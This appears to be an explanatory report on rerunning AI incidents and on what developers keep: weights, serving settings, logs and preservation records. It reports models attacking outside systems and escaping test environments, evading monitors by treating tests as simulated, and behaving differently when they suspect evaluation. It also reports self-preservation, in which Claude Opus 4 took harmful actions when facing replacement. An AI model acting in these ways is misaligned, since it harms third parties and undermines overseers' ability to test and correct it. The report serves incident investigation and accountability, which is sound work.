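The researchers also tried making it clearer that the internet connection was real. Just before the model committed to the upload, this raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the change. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns. A company that tried to prevent a repeat by making its tests look more realistic would have chosen a fix that did not work on this model.

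In the medication case, the investigator could add a line to the app's hidden instructions telling the chatbot to refer questions about stopping a medicine to a doctor. If the count fell from 22 in 100 to 1 in 100, the fix would probably have helped. It would also be worth placing the line 20 messages earlier, because its effect might fade, as it did with Mythos 5.

Investigators can test other fixes, those that only monitor the model, on a saved transcript. Anthropic ran its monitors on the records of its incidents and found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. These tests didn't require the old model, but investigators would need it to find out what it would have tried next after a monitor blocked it.

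### Whether a newer model can stand in

When a model has been retired, a company may offer to run the incident on its successor. AISI ran eight models on the same 100 exercises, and the results show how misleading that substitution could be.

| Model | Runs | Share that tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
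| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

If Anthropic had retired Mythos 5 before the investigation and offered Mythos 5.1 in its place, AISI would have seen about one attempt in 300 runs and might have attributed the July incident to bad luck. Testing a newer model can also overstate how often the older one makes the attempt. GPT-6 Astra, for example, made it more than four times as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

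An investigator also has no fixed ratio for estimating the old model's behavior from the new one's. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models therefore did so less than half as often in that test, but they were at least 60 times better in AISI's exercises.

A low rate also needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty getting an account, and seldom mentioned the harm. With easier access, it might have gone further. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% rate is probably too low.

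The same problem arises with more ordinary decisions. Groq, a company that hosts open models, recommended GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Llama 3.3 70B. Ku and Siddiqui ran both models on Groq and compared their decisions to approve or decline in 50 cases. The two models gave different decisions in 19 cases, or 38%, with a 95% interval of 25.9% to 51.8%. In 18 of those, the old model approved and the replacement declined. Approvals fell from 23 to 6.

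Random variation does not explain a difference of that size. Each model had answered every case three times, and in each of the two model families the answers varied in only 2 of 100 model-case pairs. But Ku and Siddiqui made the comparison by pairing answers that Siddiqui had already collected for another purpose, and the models ran under different settings. The Llama model could write at most 120 tokens, while the replacement could write 900 and had a setting for how much to reason, so some of the 19 reversals may come from the settings. The result is a good reason not to assume that a replacement will decide the same way, but it is weak evidence of how often replacements differ in general.

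If the old model declined a person's application, the replacement's decision on the same application is almost useless as evidence. The replacement may also decline it just because it declines almost every application.

Testing the newer model is still useful for finding out whether current users face the same danger. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a product needs that answer more urgently than an explanation of the old incident.

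### Why a few clean runs prove little

Companies can easily produce clean runs of a newer model, and for a rare fault they mean almost nothing. Consider a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs, 1 − 0.999^*n* has to reach 0.95, which gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

An investigator therefore needs about 3,000 runs. With 500 runs, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 39%, and with 50 it is just under 5%. If a company runs the woman's conversation 50 times on its latest model and gets 50 sensible replies, it would have got the same result about 95% of the time even if that model had the old fault at the same rate.

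A zero in AISI's table means no attempts in 300 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. That limit could be somewhat higher because the runs were three repetitions of 100 exercises and so were not fully independent.

Showing that a fix has made a rare behaviour rarer is harder still. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 at the usual 5% significance threshold, an investigator would need roughly 47,000 runs with the fix and as many without it. Starting each run close to the failure greatly reduces that number, because the behaviour is usually more common there. This is a good reason to load the woman's conversation just before the ninth reply, provided the investigator reports the result as the rate from that point on.

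### What records settle on their own

Many investigations don't need a rerun. AISI's incident report described what Mythos 5 had done on August 4, more than 11 weeks before the institute published its replay. The transcripts were enough to establish which project the model had targeted and what it had submitted, which were the urgent facts for the maintainer.

Reruns also don't help find incidents that nobody has noticed. AISI searched around 40,000 old test transcripts, containing almost four million messages, for similar behaviour. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts. It later realised it had missed some runs with internet access, and found a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as serious. If Anthropic had kept its old models but deleted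 these transcripts, it would not have known what to rerun.

Some remedies are right whatever caused the behaviour. Test environments can be cut off from the internet without anyone knowing why Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, and Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if this had been done as intended.

Records can sometimes show how often a model failed. If the company behind the medication app had logs of 5,000 conversations in which people complained about side effects, reviewers could count how often the chatbot encouraged them to stop taking their tablets. This count might be better than one from a rerun because it covers what real users wrote, but it would be weaker evidence of what caused the chatbot's responses. People who complain about their doctors may differ from other users in many ways, and the logs would not contain the same conversation without the complaint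 about the doctor.

I would give the most weight to comparing reruns that differ in one condition, because the comparison does not depend on the model describing itself accurately. Anthropic puts more trust in reading a model's reasoning and asking it follow-up questions, partly because researchers have more experience with those methods. That experience does matter for interpretation, but the company's first account of its incidents relied heavily on the models' reasoning, and it had to correct that account.

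### When a rerun misleads

Every replay is a test, and a model that recognises this may behave differently. In AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident for that reason. Its rate of 32% may be too high, because a model that recognises a simulation may attack targets that it would leave alone in reality.

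Recognising a test can also make a model look better than it is. The newer Claude models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that AISI was testing their conduct, and they generally did not attack when they suspected this. The team therefore could not tell whether Anthropic had made these models safer or they had become better at spotting the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, though when the researchers asked afterwards, it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases. Its results are easier to trust than its successors', which is one more reason to rerun the model involved in the incident.

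This problem is likely to grow. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares figures from Anthropic's audits of its models. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers found signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema notes that Anthropic offers little estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

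The wording of a question can also matter. When AISI asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of seven models gave answers that conflicted with their actions. The conflict was clear in just three models when AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real.

An ordinary chat is easier to replay convincingly than a task on the internet. If the investigator has everything the model received, including the woman's whole conversation and the hidden instructions, the rerun can use the same text, and the model has no way to tell it from the original. Mythos 5 had been working with live websites, so AISI had to simulate their responses, and any flaw in the simulation could have revealed that it was a test.

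## What must be saved besides the weights

A developer that has kept a snapshot's weights can load them years later and get fluent replies. But these may differ from the replies users received at the time, because replies also depend on the serving system and on the model's full input, some of which users never saw.

### The components and what goes wrong without them

The table starts with the arithmetic and works outwards to the product.

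| Component | What it does | What goes wrong in a rerun without it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Sets how many digits the computer keeps for each number | Close choices between tokens can go the other way. If the service ran a compressed copy of the weights, the full copy may behave differently |
| Tokenizer and chat format | Turn text into tokens and mark who wrote each message | The wrong tokenizer produces gibberish. The wrong format is harder to notice, because the model still answers but may confuse the app's instructions with the user's words |
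| Running code and hardware | Do the arithmetic and pick each token | Faults that affected users disappear, and new ones may take their place |
| Sampling settings | Control how readily the system picks less probable tokens and how long the model may reason or write | Rare replies become more or less common than they were |
| Hidden instructions | Give the model its role, tone and rules | The rerun tests the model without the product's influence |
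| Conversation history and stored memory | Supply earlier messages and notes from past chats | The model lacks facts about the user that shaped the reply |
| Tools and retrieved pages | Let the model search, read pages and take actions | The model reads today's page, or no page |
| Safety filters | Block or replace messages | The rerun produces replies that no user would have received, or a refusal has no visible cause |
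| Routing | Chooses which model or server handles a message | The investigator tests a model or server that did not produce the reply |

A wrong guess about the temperature can be enough to spoil a count. If one token is *r* times as probable as another at a temperature of 1, it is *r*^(1/*T*) times as probable at temperature *T*. In the earlier example, "talking" had a probability of 60% and "stopping" 2%, a ratio of 30. If the app ran at a temperature of 1 and the investigator uses 0.5, the ratio becomes 30², or 900, and the dangerous reply almost never appears.

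In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for about six weeks that its work had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three unrelated changes in the product around the model. The changes affected Claude Code's settings, history and instructions, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the details. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program look frozen, and it restored the old default on April 7 after users objected. On March 26, it shipped a change that was meant to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program discard it again at every later turn, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it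 had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

The third change, made on April 16, added a line to the hidden instructions that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. When engineers later removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the line on April 20.

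An investigator with only the weights of Claude Opus 4.6 would have found nothing wrong with them. The investigator would also need the exact day, because a session on April 5 could have been affected by both the lower reasoning setting and the lost history, one on April 12 by neither, and one on April 18 by the word limit. Anthropic could not reproduce the complaints at first, although it had the model, the code and the staff who had written it. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the history bug in most of Anthropic's own sessions.

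### Why the same weights can give different answers at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, the most common reply to the Feynman request in Thinking Machines' experiment appeared only 78 times in 1,000.

A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number. When Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

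A model does an enormous number of such additions for every token. In some programs, their order can vary because the chip's many cores, or small processors, finish their work at unpredictable times. That isn't the cause here, though many engineers believed it was. Thinking Machines ran one large matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same numbers each time.

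The size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, varies with how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the user can neither see nor control. A large batch provides enough work for each core to calculate whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds up the partial totals. This changes the rounding. Usually there is no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, the other one may be chosen, and the rest of the reply then builds on it.

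Thinking Machines solved the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this made it slower. In a separate test on one chip with a much smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took about 60% longer than the ordinary software, though the company attributed much of the slowdown to code it had not yet optimised.

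Developers could use this method to make past replies exactly repeatable, but they would have to accept that drawback on all their traffic before any incident happens. If they switch it on afterwards, the reruns will match each other but not the original reply. A different chip or software version can also change the computed values, so developers would have to keep the original hardware and software too, along with the random seed for any reply sampled above temperature zero. The main benefit would be that an exact match could show that a disputed transcript is genuine.

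Exact repetition adds little to an estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. A hundred identical texts count as one observation, so the investigator has to let the random choices vary. Small rounding differences also tend to affect the wording more than the substance. In the approve-or-decline cases that Ku and Siddiqui reprocessed, decisions hardly ever changed between repetitions at temperature zero, but the wording of the reasons changed in 40 of 100 model-case pairs for the Llama models and 24 of 100 for the GPT-OSS models.

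However, stability depends on the task. In Sarkar's study of prompt structure, when the most consistent model produced two lists from the same prompt, an average of 96% of the items in either list appeared in both. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average was 39%. An investigator therefore has to measure the ordinary variation in each case before drawing conclusions from a difference.

### Incidents that leave no trace in the weights

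Faults in the serving system can do far more damage than the rounding differences that normally occur when a model runs. In August and early September 2025, Claude gave some users noticeably worse answers. Anthropic said the problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone", as quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), written for Anthropic, describes the three bugs.

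In one incident, a routing error that began on August 5 sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. A routine change to how the service distributed traffic then increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. After one misrouted message, a user's next messages were likely to be misrouted too, so a few people saw the problem repeatedly while most never did.

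An outsider could easily have missed the routing fault even while it was active. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, someone who sent 100 separate requests in mid-August had a 45% chance (0.992^100) of never reaching a wrong server. The chance was far higher on other companies' platforms, since McAllister reports that the fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

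Another fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies and obvious errors in code.

The remaining fault came from numerical precision. The model calculated token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the chips work naturally in 32 bits. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted only some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the best token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. When engineers removed it the following August, believing they had fixed the cause, they exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens.

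This type of fault could turn a safe reply into a dangerous one. Suppose it had occurred just after the words "you could try" in the medication case and removed "talking", which had a probability of 60%. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to total 100% would have raised the probability of "stopping" from 2% to 5%. A rerun on the preserved weights with working code would give 2%, so the investigator would miss the fault.

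To reproduce such a fault, a developer would need the exact code from the day it occurred, the same compiler and settings, and the same kind of chip. Keeping all that in working order for years is expensive. According to McAllister, this fault came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic withdrew the faulty code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it was never able to reproduce the problem on that model.

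An easier measure is to log which server, software version and type of chip produced each reply. An investigator could then check whether complaints came mostly from one group of servers without rerunning the model. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), gives the affected models and dates, but someone with a bad reply from August 20 could not tell from it whether that request had gone to the wrong server.

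### Websites that have changed since

Models that use tools also depend on other people's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around a requirement to provide a token or pay a fee for data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified.

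Saved weights cannot restore the websites a model used during an incident. Once a site's owner has repaired the flaw, the same model sending the same commands will get an error message. Investigators also should not repeat the test on the live site, because submitting another sensitive form would cause another incident. They need the text of every page and tool response that the model received, and a record of the limits on its tools that day.

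Even a complete recording covers only the path the model took the first time. If the model follows a different link in the rerun, there is no saved page to show it, and the investigator has to make one up, as AISI's simulator did for Mythos 5. Outsiders could not build such a simulation of these newer cases because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many details, both at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

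### What a preservation package can establish without the model

Sometimes nobody will be able to run the model again, and the only evidence will be what somebody saved at the time. For this situation, Ku and Siddiqui propose a "Verification-Time Preservation Package," a file that a company compiles when a model's output helps decide something consequential, such as whether to approve a payment. It contains the model's version and host, the settings, the instructions and tools, the policies and evidence behind the decision, and the outcome. It also states whether anyone can still run the model, and under what arrangement.

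The package can show that nobody has altered the record. The company calculates a digest, a short code derived from the file's exact contents, which changes if even one character does. Ku and Siddiqui also require the company to finalize the record of what a decision was based on by the time it makes the decision, so that it cannot revise the record after a complaint. The company can call the check independent only if the verifier signs it and is not under the company's control.

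An intact and complete record lets a reviewer reconstruct what went into a decision, but it doesn't show what the model would have decided if one of those things had been different. To preserve evidence about that, the company has to test variations while the model is still available. It chooses the variations and the method of analysis in advance, runs the original and altered inputs in pairs, and saves every raw answer. A bank could use this method to test whether its model's decisions change with an applicant's postcode, and could still use the results after retiring the model.

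The company also has to know how much the model's decisions vary between identical runs. Ku and Siddiqui calculate that if 30 repetitions all give the same decision, the model could still give a different one in up to about 11% of runs. Lowering that limit below 2.4% takes 157 identical decisions, assuming the repetitions are independent.

Companies should save raw answers from the start. Sarkar began saving them partway through a study, after the runs on GPT-OSS 20B, so a later analysis of how the answers differed had to leave that model out.

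An investigator cannot use the package to answer a question that nobody thought to test. Ku and Siddiqui accept this and would have the company openly list the untested questions instead of running them on a replacement model. So far, the proposal consists of a file format and an example. It suits decisions with a few possible outcomes and predictable disputes better than it suits a chat app, where nobody would have known in advance to test whether a complaint about a doctor affects advice about tablets. A chat company could still run a fixed set of risky conversations each time it changes the model or its instructions, and keep the replies. If the set included conversations with people who wanted to stop their medication, the investigator would at least have some related replies from the version involved in the incident.

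### A preservation record for the medication case

Suppose that the company behind the medication app had kept a record of this kind. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Time and app version | May 12, 2026, 9:47 p.m.; version 3.8 | App company |
| Model and host | Dated snapshot from November 2025, through the developer's own API | App company |
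| Status of the weights | Retired in October 2026; the developer has kept a copy | Developer |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0; replies of up to 600 tokens | App company |
| Hidden instructions | Version 41, including "affirm the user's feelings before anything else" | App company |
| Conversation | Nine messages from the woman and the first eight replies, followed by the ninth | App company and the woman |
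| Stored memory | One note from April: "prefers natural remedies" | App company |
| Retrieved pages | A forum page about side effects, read before the seventh reply; full text saved | App company |
| Safety filters | The ninth reply passed; version of the filter unknown | Developer, perhaps |
| Routing, server and chip | Not recorded | Developer, perhaps |
| Integrity | Digest calculated the same evening; no independent verifier | App company |
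| Untested questions | Effects of the note, the forum page and the complaint about the doctor | Nobody |

The investigator can now see two new possible causes in the record, the note and the forum page, neither of which appears in the woman's transcript. Most of the gaps in the record concern the developer's side of the service, so the investigator also knows what to ask the developer for.

### Three levels of fidelity

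What the rerun can prove depends on how much of this the investigator can restore. Suppose the investigator reruns the ninth reply 100 times at each of three levels of restoration.

| Level | What the investigator restores | Replies that encourage stopping (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | The snapshot and the woman's transcript, with a standard chat format and default settings | 1 in 100 |
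| Weights and serving system | The same, with the original code, settings, hidden instructions and filters | 9 in 100 |
| Weights, serving system, full inputs and outside state | The same, with the stored note and the forum page | 22 in 100 |

An investigator with only the weights would probably conclude that the woman had been very unlucky. The full rerun shows that the product gave dangerous advice to someone in her position about one time in five. Comparing the levels also suggests where to look for the cause, but each level restores several things at once, so the investigator would still have to test the note and the forum page separately.

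A weights-only rerun leaves out the app's instructions, so a low count of harmful replies is weak evidence that the product was safe. A high count is stronger evidence that the model itself contributed to the harm. If the model encouraged the user in 30 of 100 runs without the app's instructions, the developer could not blame those instructions alone.

The level an investigation needs depends on the incident. Anthropic's serving faults of 2025 would require at least the second level, and the attack by Mythos 5 would require the third. When new weights caused the problem, as in the GPT-4o update, investigators could learn a lot from the first level, but not the effect of users' stored notes.

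Developers should save the weights first. An engineer can often rebuild a missing setting or instruction from logs, or try several plausible versions, but nobody can reconstruct weights from a description of them. Hidden instructions and settings should come next, because they take up almost no space and can change the result of a rerun a great deal. Anthropic's promise to preserve its released models covers their weights but not these instructions and settings, so saving them depends on other policies.

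### Keeping the user's conversation

The most sensitive part of the record is the conversation. The woman's messages contain her diagnosis, her medication and her opinion of her doctor, who has not agreed to having it stored. If a company keeps everything for years in case of an investigation, hackers and curious employees could also read it.

Protecting users' privacy can slow an investigation, as it did with the 2025 faults. McAllister explains that Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so they could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. In the 2026 Claude Code case, Anthropic said the fixes were possible because users had submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples.

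A company that keeps the full record only when a user reports a problem may lose the records of problems that users don't notice in time. A report button could save the hidden instructions, stored notes and retrieved pages together with the visible messages, but the woman thought the advice was reasonable and followed it, and she was not in hospital until two weeks later. A company that deleted unreported conversations after seven days would have nothing left by then, while one that kept them for 30 days could still save hers if somebody contacted it quickly. Legal minimum retention periods also limit a company's choice.

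A company can also keep a digest of the conversation and leave the text with the user. Ku and Siddiqui allow a record to contain a digest instead of the input. If the woman had saved an export of the chat, an investigator could calculate its digest and check it against the company's. The company should mix a random value into the calculation. Otherwise, someone could work out a short message by trying likely sentences. A digest cannot restore a conversation that the woman has deleted, and a screenshot would not match the digest.

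Investigators can reduce the exposure further by removing names before anyone else reads the transcript. Replacing the doctor's name with another of similar length probably won't affect the reply, and they can check by running both versions and comparing the counts. Removing the drug's name would be riskier, because the model may give different advice about different antidepressants.

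## What developers have promised to keep

The developer controls almost everything a rerun needs, apart from the conversation and the app company's own instructions. The investigator in the medication case can run the old snapshot only if the developer decided to keep it, probably before anyone complained. Anthropic has made a general promise about keeping old snapshots, while OpenAI has described what it did with one model after an incident.

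### Anthropic's commitment of November 2025

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", even if Anthropic never releases them to the public.

Anthropic also promised to write a post-deployment report on each model it withdraws and to keep the report with the weights. For each report, staff interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about future models. Anthropic did not promise to act on those preferences or to publish the reports. It tried the process on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers were mostly neutral about its retirement but included a request for a standard interview procedure, which Anthropic then wrote.

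The announcement gives four reasons for concern about retiring models:

- Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 mostly argued for its survival by ethical means, but it took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option.
- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Retirement restricts research on past models, including comparisons with current ones.
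- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

Investigating incidents is not among the listed reasons. An investigator could reasonably appeal to the third reason, but the purpose of an archive affects what a company puts in it. Someone who misses Claude Sonnet 3.6 would probably be happy with a copy that runs on new hardware under slightly different instructions, whereas an investigator needs the instructions and filters that were in force when the incident happened.

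The interview wouldn't help with the medication case either. The model could not recall the woman's conversation, so anything it said about the ninth reply would be a guess. The rest of the report might be more useful, because Anthropic plans to keep its own analysis of the model's deployment alongside the interview. If that analysis included the model's known faults and the dates of changes to the serving system, an investigator should ask for it first. Anthropic has not said that it will include those details.

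### Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but did more than it had promised. It kept the model available to all paying users of claude.ai, its chat service, and to programmers who apply for API access, which it said it intended to grant liberally. It also gave the model a newsletter, because the model had said in its interview that it was interested in writing.

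The API is more useful to an investigator than claude.ai, where the model runs with the service's current standing instructions, which may have changed since the incident. Through the API, the investigator can supply the instructions an app company was using at the time. Somebody investigating a 2025 incident with Opus 3 could therefore rerun the conversation a hundred times without asking Anthropic to do it.

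Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users loved it and researchers found it unusually interesting. Anthropic also described it as its most aligned model at the time of release. A model with a record of giving dangerous advice would be less likely to qualify on those grounds, though it would be more useful to investigators. Anthropic said it was not committing to similar steps for every model, because the cost of keeping models available rises with their number. It has since retired Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, among others. It has promised to keep their weights, but neither announcement gives outsiders a right to run them.

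### How far the promise would carry an investigation

The table compares the commitment with what an investigator might need.

| What the investigator needs | Does the commitment cover it? |
|---|---|
| The weights of a released model | Yes |
| The weights of an unreleased model that staff use a lot | Yes, for use after the announcement |
| The weights of a research model that few people use | Probably not |
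| Copies of the weights from earlier stages of training | Not mentioned |
| A version that the public used for only a few days | Probably, but the wording is unclear |
| A customer's fine-tuned version | Not mentioned |
| The hidden instructions, filters and routing of a given day | Not mentioned |
| Permission to run the model | No |
| Proof that the weights still exist and are unaltered | No |

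The limit on internal models matters because several of the most serious recent incidents happened during testing. Anthropic did not define "significant" use, so the internal research model that broke into outside systems and then stopped would be a borderline case if only a handful of people had used it. Anthropic could rerun that model because it still had the weights, but the promise might not have required the company to keep them.

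Copies of a model saved during training, called checkpoints, could help explain where a behaviour came from. AISI could not establish why Mythos 5 tended to reach whichever conclusion let it continue its task. If a developer had kept a checkpoint from the end of each stage of training, researchers could run the same scenario on each one and see when the tendency first appeared. Keeping one checkpoint per stage would take far less storage than keeping every copy.

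Anthropic's promise to keep released models leaves some doubt about a version withdrawn soon after release, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was. If Anthropic put a faulty version into its chat service on a Friday and withdrew it on the Monday, a plain reading of the promise would cover that version, because the public had used it. But the company might treat it as a failed update to an existing model and keep only the version it went back to. This is less likely because Anthropic gives each snapshot its own fixed identifier. The promise is less certain to cover versions that a company tries out on a small share of users. A promise to keep every set of weights used to answer someone outside the company would remove the ambiguity.

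Weights are also useless without code that can run them. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on whether such promises benefit AI systems, assumes that preserving weights also means keeping the model's architecture and the code that runs it. That is a fair reading of Anthropic's promise, because the company says it wants to be able to make past models available again. If so, an investigator could count on being able to rerun the model itself but would have to ask what else survived.

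Outsiders have no way to check that Anthropic is keeping its promise. A developer could partly fix this by publishing a digest of a model's weights on the day of release, which an inspector could later check against the stored file. A match would not show that the file still runs. Opus 3 is still available, but Anthropic kept it running, so its availability doesn't show that other models could be restarted after years in storage. Restarting a few stored models every year would be a better test.

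The promise may also end too early. A serious incident could bankrupt the company responsible, and the commitment would then lapse just as courts and regulators started asking for evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests a commitment to have someone else take over the weights if the company closes before they are safe to release. A sale would be less clear-cut. If the buyer ran Anthropic as a subsidiary, the company would still exist, but a buyer that absorbed it could argue that the promise had expired.

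### Critics of the commitment

Mowshowitz called the commitments excellent first steps and said they went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs. He assumed Anthropic had already been keeping its weights, so he saw the main change as its saying so publicly. He also thought Anthropic should keep its major models available in some form, even if access was slow and expensive, partly so that people could study them.

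Pliny the Liberator, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, wanted Anthropic to go further and publish the weights of its old models. Mowshowitz considers this unreasonable because the weights contain trade secrets. Another commentator, Janus, agreed that the company had good reasons not to publish them, but argued that it should keep running the models or pay a trusted third party to do so. Janus's suggestion would help investigators, since the company responsible for an incident would no longer be the only one able to rerun it.

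According to Mowshowitz, Simon Willison, the programmer who described users' reaction to losing GPT-4o, was entirely in favour of archiving weights but called two of the four reasons given "bizarre science fiction". People can therefore support the archive without agreeing about whether models have interests.

*Model weight preservation* takes the possibility of such interests seriously but argues that storing weights would probably do models little good. It compares the weights to a person's DNA. If a laboratory kept your DNA and later used it to create new people, you would not survive as one of them. According to the essay, the commitment is valuable mainly as a precedent for treating AI systems with care. The essay also argues that a promise with exceptions for safety would be more credible than an absolute one, and cites Olle Häggström's view that a company may have to delete an extremely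 dangerous model.

These doubts don't weaken the case for keeping models as evidence, because a rerun works whether or not anything has survived in the philosophical sense. But the two purposes could conflict. The essay suggests that slightly modified weights might serve a model's welfare about as well as the originals, or better, while a rerun needs the originals because even a small change could alter the behaviour under investigation. A company that improved an old model for welfare reasons would have to keep the unmodified copy as well.

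### OpenAI's retired models

OpenAI's page on withdrawn models contains no promise to keep the weights after the shutdown date. The company behind the medication app might be able to keep its old model running if it planned ahead and bought dedicated capacity, which OpenAI may sell to some customers. That would help an investigator only if the company cooperated.

OpenAI has also been closing services that customers would need to recreate an old product. On May 7, 2026, it stopped offering self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027, existing customers will not be able to start new training. After that, a company that has lost its fine-tuned version could not rebuild it through this service, even if the original model was still available. OpenAI also set November 30, 2026, as the shutdown date for reusable prompts, which let customers store their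 instructions with OpenAI, and told them to move the text into their own code. An app company that moved only its current instructions may have lost its record of what it told the chatbot in May.

The strongest public pressure on OpenAI to preserve a model has come from people who miss GPT-4o. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition from February 2026, asked the company to release the weights for non-commercial research and not to delete the GPT-4 series. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), the petition had 472 signatures by October 11. An older petition, which asked only that OpenAI keep GPT-4o available, had 23,930. Most of the signatories evidently wanted to keep talking to the model, so a stored copy that nobody could use would not have satisfied them.

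At the end of July, a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. If OpenAI had not yet decided, the coalition wanted it at least to promise publicly not to delete the weights. 量子位 reported in October that OpenAI had not replied.

The coalition argued that publication would be safe because OpenAI's own assessment from August 2024 had rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. That assessment was seven months older than the version the coalition wanted, which weakens the argument. The fallback request, a promise not to delete the weights, does not depend on this argument because OpenAI could keep that promise without releasing anything.

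The March 2025 version that the coalition asked for would be useful in incident research as a baseline for measuring how much the sycophantic April update changed the model. But investigators would also need the withdrawn April version. The coalition did not ask for it, since admirers of a model have little reason to request its worst version.

### The model behind the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI has been more forthcoming about a model that the public never used. In July 2026, it was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws when some of them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, each with tools and a task to complete. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 agents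 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

A forum post, *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior*, mentions that OpenAI did not delete the weights of the model it withdrew. The post gives no source, but OpenAI's statements support the claim. In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) described the model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. It said that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access".

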